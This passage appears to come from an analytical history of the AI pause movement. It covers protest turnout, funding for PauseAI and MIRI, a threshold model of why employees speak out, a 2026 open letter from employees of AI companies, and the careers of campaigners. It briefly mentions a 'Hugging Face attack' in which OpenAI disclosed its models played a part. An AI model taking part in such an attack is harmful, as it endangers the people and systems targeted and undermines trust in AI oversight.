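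| June 2025 | PauseAI, outside DeepMind | A few dozen, or about 60 | Transformer; an independent roundup of AI protests |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug, King's Cross | About 300 at its peak | Transformer |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI, Downing Street | "Hundreds", or about 1,000 | Anews; TASS, quoted by Подмосковье сегодня |
| 5 December 2026 | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion, central London | "Hundreds" | Mills |

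Before the summer of 2025, no PauseAI protest in Britain had drawn as many as 50 people. The February 2026 march was several times larger than any before it, but PauseAI's share of this growth depends on how one counts. Pull the Plug estimated 500 people over the whole day, including a discussion after the march. Miller said the two groups turned out in equal numbers, so a stricter count gives PauseAI about 150. He thought that was slightly too low, because many people came for both causes and PauseAI had received more sign-ups, but he admitted that nobody could see the whole crowd at once. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer remembered marching with "thousands of other people", which no other count supports.

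The figure of 1,000 for November is plausible but uncertain. Mills also gives it, though perhaps from the same source, while the Turkish agency Anadolu reported only hundreds. By either count, the London turnout was unusually large. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports a crowd of about two dozen. That rally took place on 17 September, soon after Coxon's warning, in the city where OpenAI has its headquarters.

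Far fewer people do the regular work. In spring 2026 PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who each spent more than three hours a month working behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 people who would fairly reliably attend an event when asked. Even if all 100 had marched in February, most of the crowd would have been occasional supporters or members of other groups. A year earlier Miller had run the British chapter largely by himself, but he has since gained a deputy, Matilda da Rui.

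The federation passed 15 national groups in the first half of 2026, and the Guardian counted 17 countries in October. The groups vary widely. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and its own paid staff, and it started ten local groups in about six months. Elsewhere, a chapter could begin with one motivated volunteer and end when that person got busy or moved away. The federation has no organised presence in Asia, a serious gap for a movement that wants a treaty China would have to sign.

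By June 2026, about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, or roughly 50 a week. The Guardian reported that applications doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. Foot wrote that "tens of thousands" had signed up to the campaign within days. If both figures are right, the larger one must include people who did something much easier than volunteering, such as joining a mailing list. Neither figure measures how many of these people were still active a few months later.

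### Do the protests double every seven months?

In a plea for funding in spring 2026, Miller wrote that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had doubled very roughly every seven months. If it continued to do so from the 300 people of February 2026, attendance after *t* months would be

300 × 2^(*t*/7).

By February 2029, 36 months later, it would have doubled about five times and reached some 10,600 people. A march of one million would take nearly twelve doublings, or 82 months, until the end of 2032. Starting from the stricter count of 150 would add seven months.

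The past rate depends just as much on which count one uses. From about 20 people in May 2024 to 300 in February 2026, attendance doubled every five and a half months. With the stricter February count of 150, it doubled every seven months or a little more, which fits Miller's figure fairly well. The November march doesn't settle the matter, because the trend predicts a crowd of about 720, which is compatible with "hundreds" and not far from 1,000. The doubling time since February would be about five months if 1,000 people came and a year if 500 did.

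Miller had described two ways that PauseAI UK might succeed. In one, protests keep doubling until an AI catastrophe, serious but not fatal to humanity, makes millions of people feel that their lives are in danger. PauseAI then announces a protest, a million people come to Westminster, and the prime minister commits to opening negotiations for a global pause.

Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker who had campaigned against AI companies himself, questioned this in the comments. He supported further funding for PauseAI UK and considered Miller one of the most competent people in the field. But he pointed out that the trend would produce about 10,000 protesters by February 2029, when some forecasters expected AI to surpass top human experts. The million was a hundred times more than that, so nearly all of it had to come from the catastrophe. He then multiplied three rough guesses. He gave a 50% chance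 that the doubling would continue, a 10% chance of a suitable catastrophe, and a 10% chance that the government would respond as Miller hoped:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

Trazzi added that even this did not measure PauseAI's own contribution, since a protest of that size might happen without the group, and Britain might lack the influence to bring about a treaty.

Miller replied that the estimate was misleading because the last two events are not independent. A government is much more likely to act once a catastrophe has frightened its voters. He put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 30%, though he was very uncertain. He gave no figure for the government's response, but if it were 50%, the result would be 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 7.5%. Trazzi's multiplication is still valid if his final 10% already assumed a catastrophe and a huge march. In that case the two men disagree about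 how governments behave under pressure, and neither offered much evidence.

Miller largely accepted the criticism of the trend. He had meant to show only that protests were growing and that the growth was accelerating, not that seven months was a precise figure. He said that a protest in February 2025 was unusually small because he was busy and put less work into it, and that attendance always correlates strongly with the work of organising. This is a good reason to pay organisers, but it makes the trend harder to project, because past growth may partly reflect how much time Miller had.

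Miller's other route to success needs 10,000 dedicated volunteers who would lobby Parliament as persistently as the sugar industry lobbies in the United States. He imagined twenty in every constituency, though that would take 13,000. Trazzi guessed that there were five to ten such volunteers at the time and calculated that reaching 10,000 would take about six years at the same rate of growth. Miller preferred to measure time by AI progress, and put the chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms society at 20% with his existing staff and funding and about 50% with ten staff. He also relaxed the definition of a dedicated volunteer to someone who gives five hours a month, including time at protests.

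The autumn of 2026 was a small test of the idea that frightening news brings crowds out to protest. Weekly volunteer applications rose to about fourteen times their earlier level, while the largest London march was two to roughly three times the size of February's, if the higher counts are right. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, so it was much milder than the event Miller has in mind. But if more people want to help than PauseAI can quickly organise, the group might have the same difficulty after a real catastrophe.

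### How numbers are supposed to become influence

Fournes and da Rui explained PauseAI's theory in June 2026 by imagining a member of the European Parliament. An expert from ControlAI gives her an excellent briefing on extinction risk, and she more or less believes it. She still does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry her government is courting, and none of her voters have written to her about the issue. If constituents had been writing for six months and seemed likely to remember the issue at the next election, she would have enough political support to act on the same briefing.

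At a conference that PauseAI held in the European Parliament in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. She is only one politician, and legislators who have other reasons for not acting may ask for public support as a way to turn campaigners down without offending them.

Fournes illustrates the politician's problem with an example from his earlier work in finance. A fund manager who loses money when every other manager does can blame the market, but one who loses money alone also loses clients. People who speak out early about AI take the second kind of risk. In this theory, a visible movement shows politicians that voters care and makes people who hold the opinion less isolated. This is close to the change-of-incentives explanation, except that PauseAI hopes to create the incentives for other people.

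PauseAI expects a treaty to require more than public pressure. Its leaders list five conditions for a pause: visible public support, agreement among experts and other elites, political will in several major powers, a ready-to-use technical plan, and the ability to turn a sudden crisis into political action. They work on public support, political will and crisis response, and mostly leave expert opinion and treaty design to groups such as MIRI and ControlAI. They borrow the idea of a crisis from Mark and Paul Engler, who write about social movements and describe brief periods when far more people than usual join a movement. A movement can use such a period only if it already has organisers in place.

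PauseAI's efforts to show commitment draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that movements impress politicians through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Experienced volunteers visit politicians in person, while an online tool lets other supporters send a personalised email in under a minute. In PauseAI's first coordinated campaign, twelve chapters used the tool to generate thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. Making emails easier to send increases their number, but it also makes each one weaker evidence that the sender will remember the subject at an election.

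PauseAI's approach to recruitment is better supported. Its leaders cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. Everyone who applied believed in the cause, but those who knew other participants or had organising experience were more likely to take part. So PauseAI trains volunteers to recruit people they know and to train more organisers. It held a second PauseCon in Brussels for about eighty people from fifteen countries, and within weeks some of them had founded a Belgian chapter.

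Miller's British chapter takes this division of labour further. It doesn't regard persuading the public as its strength, because other organisations already spend heavily on that and because it expects AI progress itself to alarm people. Miller thinks people need different amounts of evidence before they become concerned, distributed along a bell curve. As AI improves, more people cross their threshold, and PauseAI's job is to give them something to do. The surge after Coxon's warning fits this account, which also implies that PauseAI can claim little credit for the concern itself and that its growth would probably stall if AI stopped producing alarming news.

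### How PauseAI thinks it could fail

Fournes and da Rui published a list of ways their movement could go wrong. One is that people come to see it as a Western campaign for a Western pause, which would strengthen the argument that China would win. PauseAI's answer is to ask only for a binding international treaty and to build chapters in Asia, but so far it has done only the first. Another risk is that the public sees its members as Luddites, an impression they think would be slow to reverse. They try to prevent this by keeping their message positive and avoiding general anti-AI sentiment.

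They also fear that newcomers with other priorities will gradually change what the movement stands for, so the global team can revoke a chapter's right to the name. Miller adds that having the main demand in the name is a useful safeguard. Joint protests increase the risk. Pull the Plug brought roughly half the people who marched in February, and most of its concerns have nothing to do with superintelligence. PauseAI was encouraged that, in the discussion afterwards, some of them accepted the idea of pausing AI. But people who want a pause for the sake of artists' copyright can lose interest once a government has protected it.

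They treat an association with violence as a potentially catastrophic failure. They promise to disown anyone who advocates violence and to refuse alliances with groups they expect to encourage it. Fournes also calls disruptive direct action "extremely counterproductive", even when it is peaceful. But in Fortune (2026), Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned that people can easily conflate campaigners for regulation or a pause with those who want to destroy technology by force.

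Finally, PauseAI might absorb money and attention that would do more good elsewhere. Its leaders concede that nobody can see what donors would otherwise have funded. They propose to watch whether PauseAI's donors also fund other valuable work, and say they would shrink the organisation or merge it with another if it did more harm than good. I find this the least convincing of their safeguards, because they would have to recognise that PauseAI should be smaller while appealing for funds to expand it.

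### Who joined?

Several leaders of these groups gave up technical careers, but of the three described here, only Miller moved from AI safety research to activism. He suspended his doctorate at Oxford to lead PauseAI UK. Fournes studied mathematics at Cambridge and spent about ten years in deep learning, the branch of AI that produced today's models. In 2023 he decided that the race to superintelligence was the most urgent danger of the time, and he then worked for PauseAI for two years without pay. Benjamin Schmidt, who helps lead PauseAI Germany, abandoned a doctorate in bioinformatics, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026).

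Trazzi also moved from AI work to activism, but by a different route. Dazed reports that he worked in AI for three years with a focus on safety and alignment, then turned to films and interviews. In September 2025, he took part in a hunger strike outside DeepMind. His fellow striker, Denys Sheremet, gave up on research and dropped out of a master's degree in AI before finishing his thesis. Like Fournes, Sheremet describes a change of belief. He had concluded that "the main problem is not technical" and that the real problem was companies racing to build human-level AI.

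Ordinary members are much less likely to have come from research. Fournes and da Rui say that most of PauseAI's early volunteers had never organised or campaigned before, and Miller says the same of a large share of his members. He sees this as an advantage because journalists find them more interesting and other inexperienced people can identify with them. Some volunteers work in fields such as law and risk management. But when PauseAI built its paid team in 2026, it deliberately recruited experienced movement builders.

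Interviews at the November march suggest that many people came because they feared human extinction. In Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, three marchers aged 24, 33 and 60 all gave it as a reason. Passers-by tend to have other worries. When Miller handed out leaflets at Brixton station in London that autumn, people stopped to talk about children losing the ability to think and colleagues doing sloppy work with AI. Those who mentioned everyone being killed were mostly young.

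Pull the Plug draws on a different population. Most of its members are between 20 and 40, and some came to AI activism from Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, two climate groups known for disruptive protests. Others were new to both activism and the cause. The Guardian met Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who joined after a summer of alarming news about AI and had never taken direct action before the Nvidia dinner.

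PauseAI counts its applicants and chapters, but its published figures don't record what people did before they joined. The share who had been AI safety researchers is therefore unknown, though it is probably small. Miller estimates that there are hundreds of such researchers around London alone, yet his chapter had only about 100 reliable participants of any background in spring 2026. Newspaper profiles may give a different impression. Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* quotes a Wall Street Journal article about young people in the San Francisco area who are leaving careers for think tanks, non-profits and protest groups. Journalists look for people who have upended their lives, so they are much less likely to write about members who kept their jobs and came to a few protests.

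## Which incentives changed, and did they change before people acted?

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 without first raising money for the new one. It could afford to because donors had given generously in 2020 and 2021, while it was scaling back its research. Its yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, and it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019.

In a status update in late 2024, MIRI projected ending the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. It had planned a fundraiser that year but decided it did not need one, partly because its stocks and bonds had done well. When a reader complained that the update gave barely any detail about MIRI's work, an employee agreed and thought it reasonable for donors to wait a year until MIRI made a proper appeal.

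Costs then grew. MIRI had expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, but its tax filing, as quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, gives a total of $6.5 million. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and to finish that year with $10 million if it raised nothing more. If it did start the year with $16 million, then everything it received in 2025 before the fundraiser, including any gains on its investments, came to about

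10 − (16 − 7.1) = $1.1 million.

Savings therefore paid for roughly 85% of MIRI's spending in the year it published the book. MIRI's leaders could change direction before finding out what donors thought, while an organisation that depends on its next grant has to persuade a funder first. This counts against the idea that money drew MIRI into advocacy. It also suggests that having money affects who is free to act on a belief, since few groups in the field could have lived on savings for two years.

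In 2024, MIRI's leaders did not know whether the new strategy would be easier or harder to fund than alignment research had been. They thought it might be easier because the case for it was simpler and extinction had become a more familiar subject. If it was harder, they would have to scale back drastically.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives money to groups working on catastrophic risks, offered to match the first $1.6 million of donations in MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser. By Christmas Eve, individuals had given about $515,000, less than a third of what MIRI needed to collect the whole grant. MIRI says it received another $1.3 million in the last week of the year, including $582,000 on the final day. Returning donors gave about $7,200 on average, roughly twice as much as new ones. So some earlier supporters were willing to pay for campaigning, though we don't know how many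 others did not give.

The two large gifts of early 2026 ended the shortage. They made up almost 80% of the $16.3 million MIRI had raised since the start of December, and MIRI's reserves roughly tripled. Donors did reward MIRI for its turn to advocacy, but the large rewards came more than two years later and mostly from two people.

### PauseAI's shorter runway

PauseAI never had savings on this scale. In an appeal published in June 2026, PauseAI Global, the federation's central organisation, put its total budget since 2023 at less than $600,000, excluding PauseAI US, which raises its own money. MIRI spent about that much in an average month of 2025. In an earlier funding plan, PauseAI reported that it had about €90,000 in the bank and that almost everyone worked as a volunteer. With another €200,000 it planned to hire people to run its social media, make videos and design its website. It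 planned to hire directors for campaigns, press and policy only at €600,000.

By June 2026 PauseAI had a small professional staff and enough money to last until October. It needed $300,000 a year to keep its executive team and hold two training conferences. With about $1 million a year it could also hire five more people, including a fundraiser, so that it would never again be "one grant away from closing". With $3.5 million it would run its first paid campaigns. Fournes was more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would let PauseAI build a large and effective movement in under two years. He was appealing for funding, which gave him an obvious reason to be optimistic, but PauseAI also reported that volunteers were already arriving faster than it could take them in, a problem more staff could help with.

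One reader asked whether the volunteers who ran local chapters knew that the central office might not exist in six months. The question was fair because the chapters, though mostly self-sufficient, depend on that office for shared tools and training.

The British chapter, PauseAI UK, had to find its own money even sooner. It cost about £100,000 a year, and the federation could pay for it only until the end of June. PauseAI UK told a reader that it had raised about £5,000 since publishing its appeal. It later posted a request on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, and reported there that it had raised about £13,000 in two months from individuals and its own community. At that rate, donations would have covered a little over three-quarters of its yearly costs. It also reported having enough money for around three months at its lowest level of spending. Nobody had yet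 pledged anything through Manifund.

The British chapter was still organising after October, and Yeni Şafak names it as the organiser of the November march to Downing Street. But four days after the march, Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, called grassroots groups very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety and wanted donors to act within weeks rather than months. The roundup is partly an appeal, since Gates used to work full-time in grassroots advocacy and the groups wrote most of the entries themselves. Still, it appeared after the Hugging Face attack and after the surge in volunteers that followed Coxon's warning, so a sudden supply of paid work does not explain the surge.

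### Which funders pay for a pause?

Large funders' actions are easier to establish than their reasons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made several small early grants to PauseAI US but gave it nothing in the main funding round of 2024. Elmore (2024) wrote that this had surprised her. A year later the same fund offered MIRI $1.6 million, so it was willing to support people who want to halt AI development. It may have preferred MIRI's record, technical work or style of campaigning, but we can't tell which from the two decisions.

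Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has spent much more on research. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, it gave $22.7 million in October 2026 to Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI. PauseAI expected to run out of money that month, and the gift was about 38 times PauseAI's budget for its first three years. This doesn't show that Coefficient Giving had turned PauseAI down. Epoch AI is an established organisation that can spend such sums, and PauseAI's most ambitious plan needed only $3.5 million a year. But the contrast fits the claim in the CeSIA essay that funders regard research as safer, and Karnofsky's warning ten years earlier that publicity could do harm.

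Yet the largest known gift to MIRI's campaign came from the same fortune. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched the foundation and have supplied most of its money. MIRI's announcement names Moskovitz, not the foundation, as the source of the $10 million, and gives no reason for the gift. A wealthy person may accept a risk that an institution with staff, advisers and a public reputation would avoid, but that is a guess about this case.

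The law is another obstacle. In an appeal for votes in an online donation contest, PauseAI US explained that many common charitable sources exclude political organisations. Supporters may also worry about what related groups do. One commenter on PauseAI Global's appeal argued that nobody could properly judge it without understanding what PauseAI US does. A staff member replied that the two are separate organisations and that a fuller account would follow. The commenter was not satisfied, and a donor with the same concern might well have waited to give.

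The Guardian reported, in an article reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, that technology insiders fund several campaigns against the acceleration of AI, and that Pull the Plug's backer is an anonymous person who works in AI. Much more money could follow from the planned share listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, according to Semafor. Anthropic executives favour Coefficient Giving, so it may distribute much of that money.

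Campaigners might then depend on people who became rich from the companies they want to stop. This need not silence the campaigners, as Pull the Plug's backer shows. But a group that asks companies to slow down will probably raise this money more easily than one that calls their employees immoral.

### Could people make a living from advocacy?

By late 2025, MIRI was offering a few new communications staff salaries they could live on. This was a change from the years when Bensinger did the communications work largely alone. But it came after MIRI's leaders had chosen their strategy, so it can help explain why new staff joined but not why the leaders changed course.

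Technical governance also pays, even for trainees. Granted AI, a directory of grants, lists an eight-week MIRI fellowship for aspiring researchers in the subject. Fellows earn $1,200 for a 40-hour week, or $30 an hour, and MIRI uses the programme to find possible full-time staff. PauseAI's most committed volunteers have received much less. One December appeal sought €21,000 to give ten volunteers stipends of €175 a month for a year, and 46 donations had raised about half of that. A year's pay at the fellowship's weekly rate would be roughly thirty times a year of those stipends, before converting currencies.

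These sums are too small to attract anyone motivated mainly by money. They matter more because they let people who already want to campaign do so full-time. Elmore began as an individual organiser and left her previous job once she received donations of between about $400 and $10,000 and a grant from the Lightspeed fund. The donors were members of Giving What We Can, who pledge part of their income to charity, and they did not need a tax deduction. In her case the money came before the full-time work, but she was already organising, and a few small gifts did not provide a secure income.

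Fournes worked unpaid for two years. Someone who does this needs savings or another person's support, just as MIRI needed its reserves. An employee with the same beliefs but a large mortgage might have kept their job, and so would not appear in accounts of people who changed their lives.

For people at AI companies, the financial incentive has probably moved in the other direction. Employees who own shares had much more to gain by staying in 2026 than in 2023, because two very large stock market listings were ahead. PauseAI could not promise a salary past October to anyone who left to join it. If more employees nevertheless spoke up while keeping their jobs, we need an explanation other than pay.

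### Why it is safer to speak in a crowd

Fournes's comparison with fund managers, who can blame the market for their losses only if everyone else lost money too, also applies to reputations. He adds the example of choosing a restaurant for a date. If the food is bad at a crowded restaurant, the crowd shares the blame, but if you chose an empty one because you had heard it was wonderful, the mistake is yours alone. An AI researcher who warns of disaster takes a similar risk, because being wrong alone looks foolish, while being wrong with the rest of the profession looks like bad luck. PauseAI Global thinks this is much of the reason why people who worry about AI in private don't say so in public.

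A threshold model makes the idea more exact. Suppose ten employees of an AI company all think privately that development is going too fast. Each will say so only after a certain number of colleagues have done it. That number is the employee's threshold. Let the ten thresholds be

0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9.

The employee with a threshold of 0 speaks whatever the others do. That is enough for the employee with a threshold of 1, and once two people have spoken, the third joins them. Eventually all ten speak. Now make one person slightly more cautious, by changing the 1 to a 2:

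0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9.

The first employee speaks, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak. An outsider would see a company in revolt in the first case and a lone eccentric in the second, even though all ten employees hold the same opinion in both cases and nine of them are as cautious as before.

An organiser could break the silence in the second group without changing anybody's mind. One way is to ask people to say something milder, which costs them less. If this lowers every threshold above zero by one, the thresholds become

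0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8,

and all ten speak after all. Another way is to collect names in private and publish them together. Nobody's threshold is higher than nine, so each employee will agree to sign if the other nine do, and no one ever has to go first.

The model treats each person's opinion as fixed, but people also learn from what others say. If a company's chief scientist calls the danger serious, a junior engineer may feel safer repeating the claim and may also have a better reason to believe it. In either case, the engineer speaks after the chief scientist. The model also requires someone with a threshold of zero, and it cannot explain why that person is willing to speak alone.

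### The letter from AI company employees

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that used both of the organiser's methods. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI systems might soon do AI research themselves, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They pointed out that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. Companies thus face much the same problem as the ten employees, except that the first to move risks losing its business as well as its reputation.

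Most of the letter's signatories signed before any names were public. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatures on the day of publication. A day later the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224, an increase of 90, or 8%. The count might have risen faster if employees had been waiting to see colleagues sign in public. The letter looks more like the second method, in which people commit privately and appear together, although the organisers may already have reached nearly everyone who was interested.

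The mild wording probably helped too. The blogger, who would have gone further himself, thought the letter was about as strong as it could be and still attract these signatories. It asked for preparations for a slowdown without calling for one now, so people could sign even if they thought the time to slow down might never come. It also left out the words "pause" and "shutdown" and did not spell out the risk of extinction.

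Some signatories were far from joining PauseAI. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who did not know what form the tools should take and hoped the resulting rules would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one.

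John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave the reason that best fits the threshold model. He hoped the letter would create "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Before the letter, hundreds of worried employees could each have believed that their worry was unusual. The letter made that harder for them and their managers to believe.

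Anthropic employees who signed the letter in July probably didn't need much courage, because their chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, as did four of his co-founders. The company had also taken a similar position before the letter appeared. In its June appeal, PauseAI Global quotes Anthropic as favouring an option to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI work.

The position at OpenAI was similar by the day of publication, though it is less clear what employees knew when they signed. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, both signed. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both issued supportive statements. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that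 society had time to adapt. Meta declined to comment, although its AI chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed.

People also had reason to change their beliefs at the same time. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face attack. The disclosure was new evidence about what AI systems might do, and it also made worry more respectable. But the statement does not mention the attack, and gathering more than 1,100 signatures across rival companies may well have taken longer than a week. The signatories said they were concerned about automated AI research, which many of them could see in their own jobs.

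Comparing companies might help separate the two explanations. If employees signed mainly because they had their leaders' permission, a smaller share should have signed at companies whose leaders kept quiet. But Anthropic has tended to attract people who worry about AI, so even a much higher share there would be hard to interpret. It would be better to follow the same employees over time and ask them privately what they believed before their bosses spoke.

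The letter is weak evidence that calling for an actual pause has become safe. In October 2026, more than two months after the letter appeared, the AI worker who funds Pull the Plug still preferred to remain anonymous. There could be many reasons for that, but someone funding protesters who disrupt industry dinners has more reason to hide it from colleagues than someone who signed a letter alongside the chief executive.

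### Which came first?

The table sets the main moves beside what people could expect to gain or lose from them at the time.

| Date | Move | Money and jobs | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February and March 2023 | Yudkowsky gave the Bankless interview and called for a worldwide shutdown in TIME | MIRI was living on earlier donations | Hinton and the heads of the AI companies had not yet issued their warnings |
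| May 2023 | Meindertsma founded PauseAI | He put his job on hold | The subject was only starting to become respectable |
| October 2023 | MIRI made public communication a priority | It had savings but no assurance from donors | Eminent scientists and company heads had spoken |
| From about 2024 | Fournes worked full-time for PauseAI | He had no pay for two years | PauseAI's protests in London drew about 20 people |
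| July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees asked for tools to pace AI | They kept their jobs | Senior colleagues signed with them |
| Autumn 2026 | Volunteer applications to PauseAI surged | Paid posts were still scarce | AI companies were themselves discussing a slowdown |

In nearly every case, people acted before the money came. Meindertsma and Fournes gave up pay to campaign, and MIRI's leaders took a risk with donors that they could have avoided by continuing to fund research. The main exceptions are the people who took paid communications jobs at MIRI, whose salaries came first, and Elmore, who received small donations before she quit her job. The claim that nobody will campaign until they are paid is therefore false, though many more people might have campaigned if they had been paid.

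Reputational incentives are harder to judge. Yudkowsky's TIME article is the clearest case of someone speaking out before it was respectable, but even he had admirers who valued his bluntness. By the time MIRI announced its new priorities that October, campaigning had become less embarrassing and more likely to work, so it is impossible to tell how much its leaders were moved by incentives and how much by their beliefs.

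Incentives clearly changed first for some of the employees who signed in July 2026, at least at Anthropic, which had already said much the same thing. Many of them may have held the opinion for years, but by then they risked less by stating it and could do so without leaving their research jobs.

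## What did advocacy cost people in careers and reputation?

Jacob Coxon took a much bigger risk than the AI company employees who signed the July letter and kept their jobs. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* reports that he said the people building superintelligence "believe it could kill us all". NDTV reported that month that he left before his equity vested. AI companies pay staff partly in shares, and employees who leave early forfeit any that have not yet vested. With a stock market listing ahead, Coxon may have given up a lot of money, but the amount depends on how many unvested shares he had and what they sell for.

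Giving up shares probably also made people take Coxon more seriously, because listeners have good reason to think that someone who does this to warn them believes the warning. Although he lost money, he reached an audience that few engineers do. Most advocates had no shares to lose, but they risked their careers, the respect of colleagues, their public reputation or, occasionally, their safety.

### Jobs and income

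Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, was able to limit his losses by putting his job on hold in 2023 rather than giving it up for good.

Holly Elmore gave up more. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that she has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank. She had also been a leader among effective altruists for about ten years. Elmore says that pursuing PauseAI forced her to quit her job and, eventually, to give up a community she loved. Donations made it easier to quit, but a researcher who has spent three years leading protests may find it hard to get another research post, especially after criticising many of the people who hire for them.

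Elmore also gained a new career. For 2026 she projected a budget of $440,000 for PauseAI US, which then had three staff. In May the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) announced a recommended grant of $200,000, about 45% of that budget. This is modest for a national campaign, but far more than she had when she started as an individual organiser.

People can also leave advocacy, as Vael Gates did. Gates founded the group Humans in Control and worked on it full-time, but by November 2026 had an employer and wrote about grassroots work in a personal capacity. Gates thinks that a shortage of money keeps salaries low and also makes organisers cautious, so that those who expect to run out pass up chances they would otherwise take.

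Nate Soares has made a financial sacrifice that has little to do with advocacy. "I do not save for retirement right now," he said in an October 2026 interview, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*, and he has not paid into his 401(k), a US workplace savings plan, for a decade. He puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at more than 50%, and if he is wrong, he will have less to live on in old age.

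If Soares stopped paying into his retirement account a decade ago because he feared AI, he was acting on his pessimism about seven years before MIRI began to campaign. That would be good evidence that he did not adopt the belief to suit the campaign. But the account dates from his job at Google, and Americans generally cannot pay into a former employer's plan, so he may have first stopped because he left the job.

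### Elmore and the effective altruists

Elmore has written more about losing her peers' respect than any other pause advocate in this history. One early quarrel was over her press release for a protest she organised outside OpenAI in early 2024. The company had changed its usage policy, which tells customers what they may do with its models, and then taken on work for the Pentagon. In the press release, Elmore referred instead to OpenAI's charter, which sets out its guiding principles, and so made a much more serious accusation.

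Elmore says she had confused the two words. She spent hours tracking down copies to correct, added notes explaining the error, and told the protesters' group chat. Mikhail Samin, who attended the protest, did not think this was enough. By her account, he sent her a draft that night accusing her of deceptive practices and called for effective altruists to set up a mechanism to restrain prominent members from acting alone. She replied that PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organisation and would not submit to one. She says she spent part of what should have been a celebration sobbing in a bathroom.

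This is Elmore's version, and Samin might describe his complaint differently. By her account, they agreed that the press release was wrong and that she had tried to correct it, but disagreed about whether she had done enough and whether she owed the community an explanation. A campaigner from a community with strict norms of accuracy will face this sort of scrutiny more often than an outsider will.

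Elmore's rift with effective altruists grew during 2025. In June she wrote in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* that she had opened her heart to them as "fellow travelers" who could share her moral burden, and that she felt betrayed when they let the AI industry charm and intimidate them. Around the end of the year she told effective altruists that she no longer considered herself one of them. She complained that they had stayed away from her protests and then cited the small turnout as a reason to dismiss a pause.

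She also accused Open Philanthropy of lying to her in 2023 about why it would not explore a pause, and said its real reason was to serve Anthropic's interests. Her evidence for this motive is weak. Karnofsky had warned in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded, that publicity could do harm, so the foundation had an older reason for caution. It could have had both reasons.

Effective altruists as a whole probably did not reject her. One member looked at the votes on her forum posts over about two years and found that most of her posts on AI had done well, including some angry comments about the community's closeness to AI companies. PauseAI US also ranked highly in the forum's 2024 donation contest, although it just missed the prize money. A post accusing readers of selling out did much worse, with 60 votes that almost cancelled out to leave a score of +3.

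Elmore answered that the problem was the people in the San Francisco area who work in AI safety and decide whom to fund and respect, not ordinary forum users. This is a reasonable distinction, since a few colleagues and grantmakers can do more to someone's career than several hundred strangers on a forum. But she also said that PauseAI US was not having particular trouble raising money and had other funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund. She had lost friends and one large potential funder, but she still had enough money to keep working.

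Some critics thought she was driving away people who agreed with her. One commenter found her late 2025 post needlessly hostile, and she accused him of threatening to stop caring about AI risk because she had made him uncomfortable. Somebody else pointed out that the commenter had made real sacrifices to work on the problem and had worked with her own team on a project promoting grassroots lobbying. Another reader defended her tone, arguing that it attracts effective altruists who are tired of their community's politeness. Both sides could be right, since anger may attract people who are disillusioned and put off those who are undecided. A campaigner who hears mainly from the people she recruits can easily overestimate how well the approach works.

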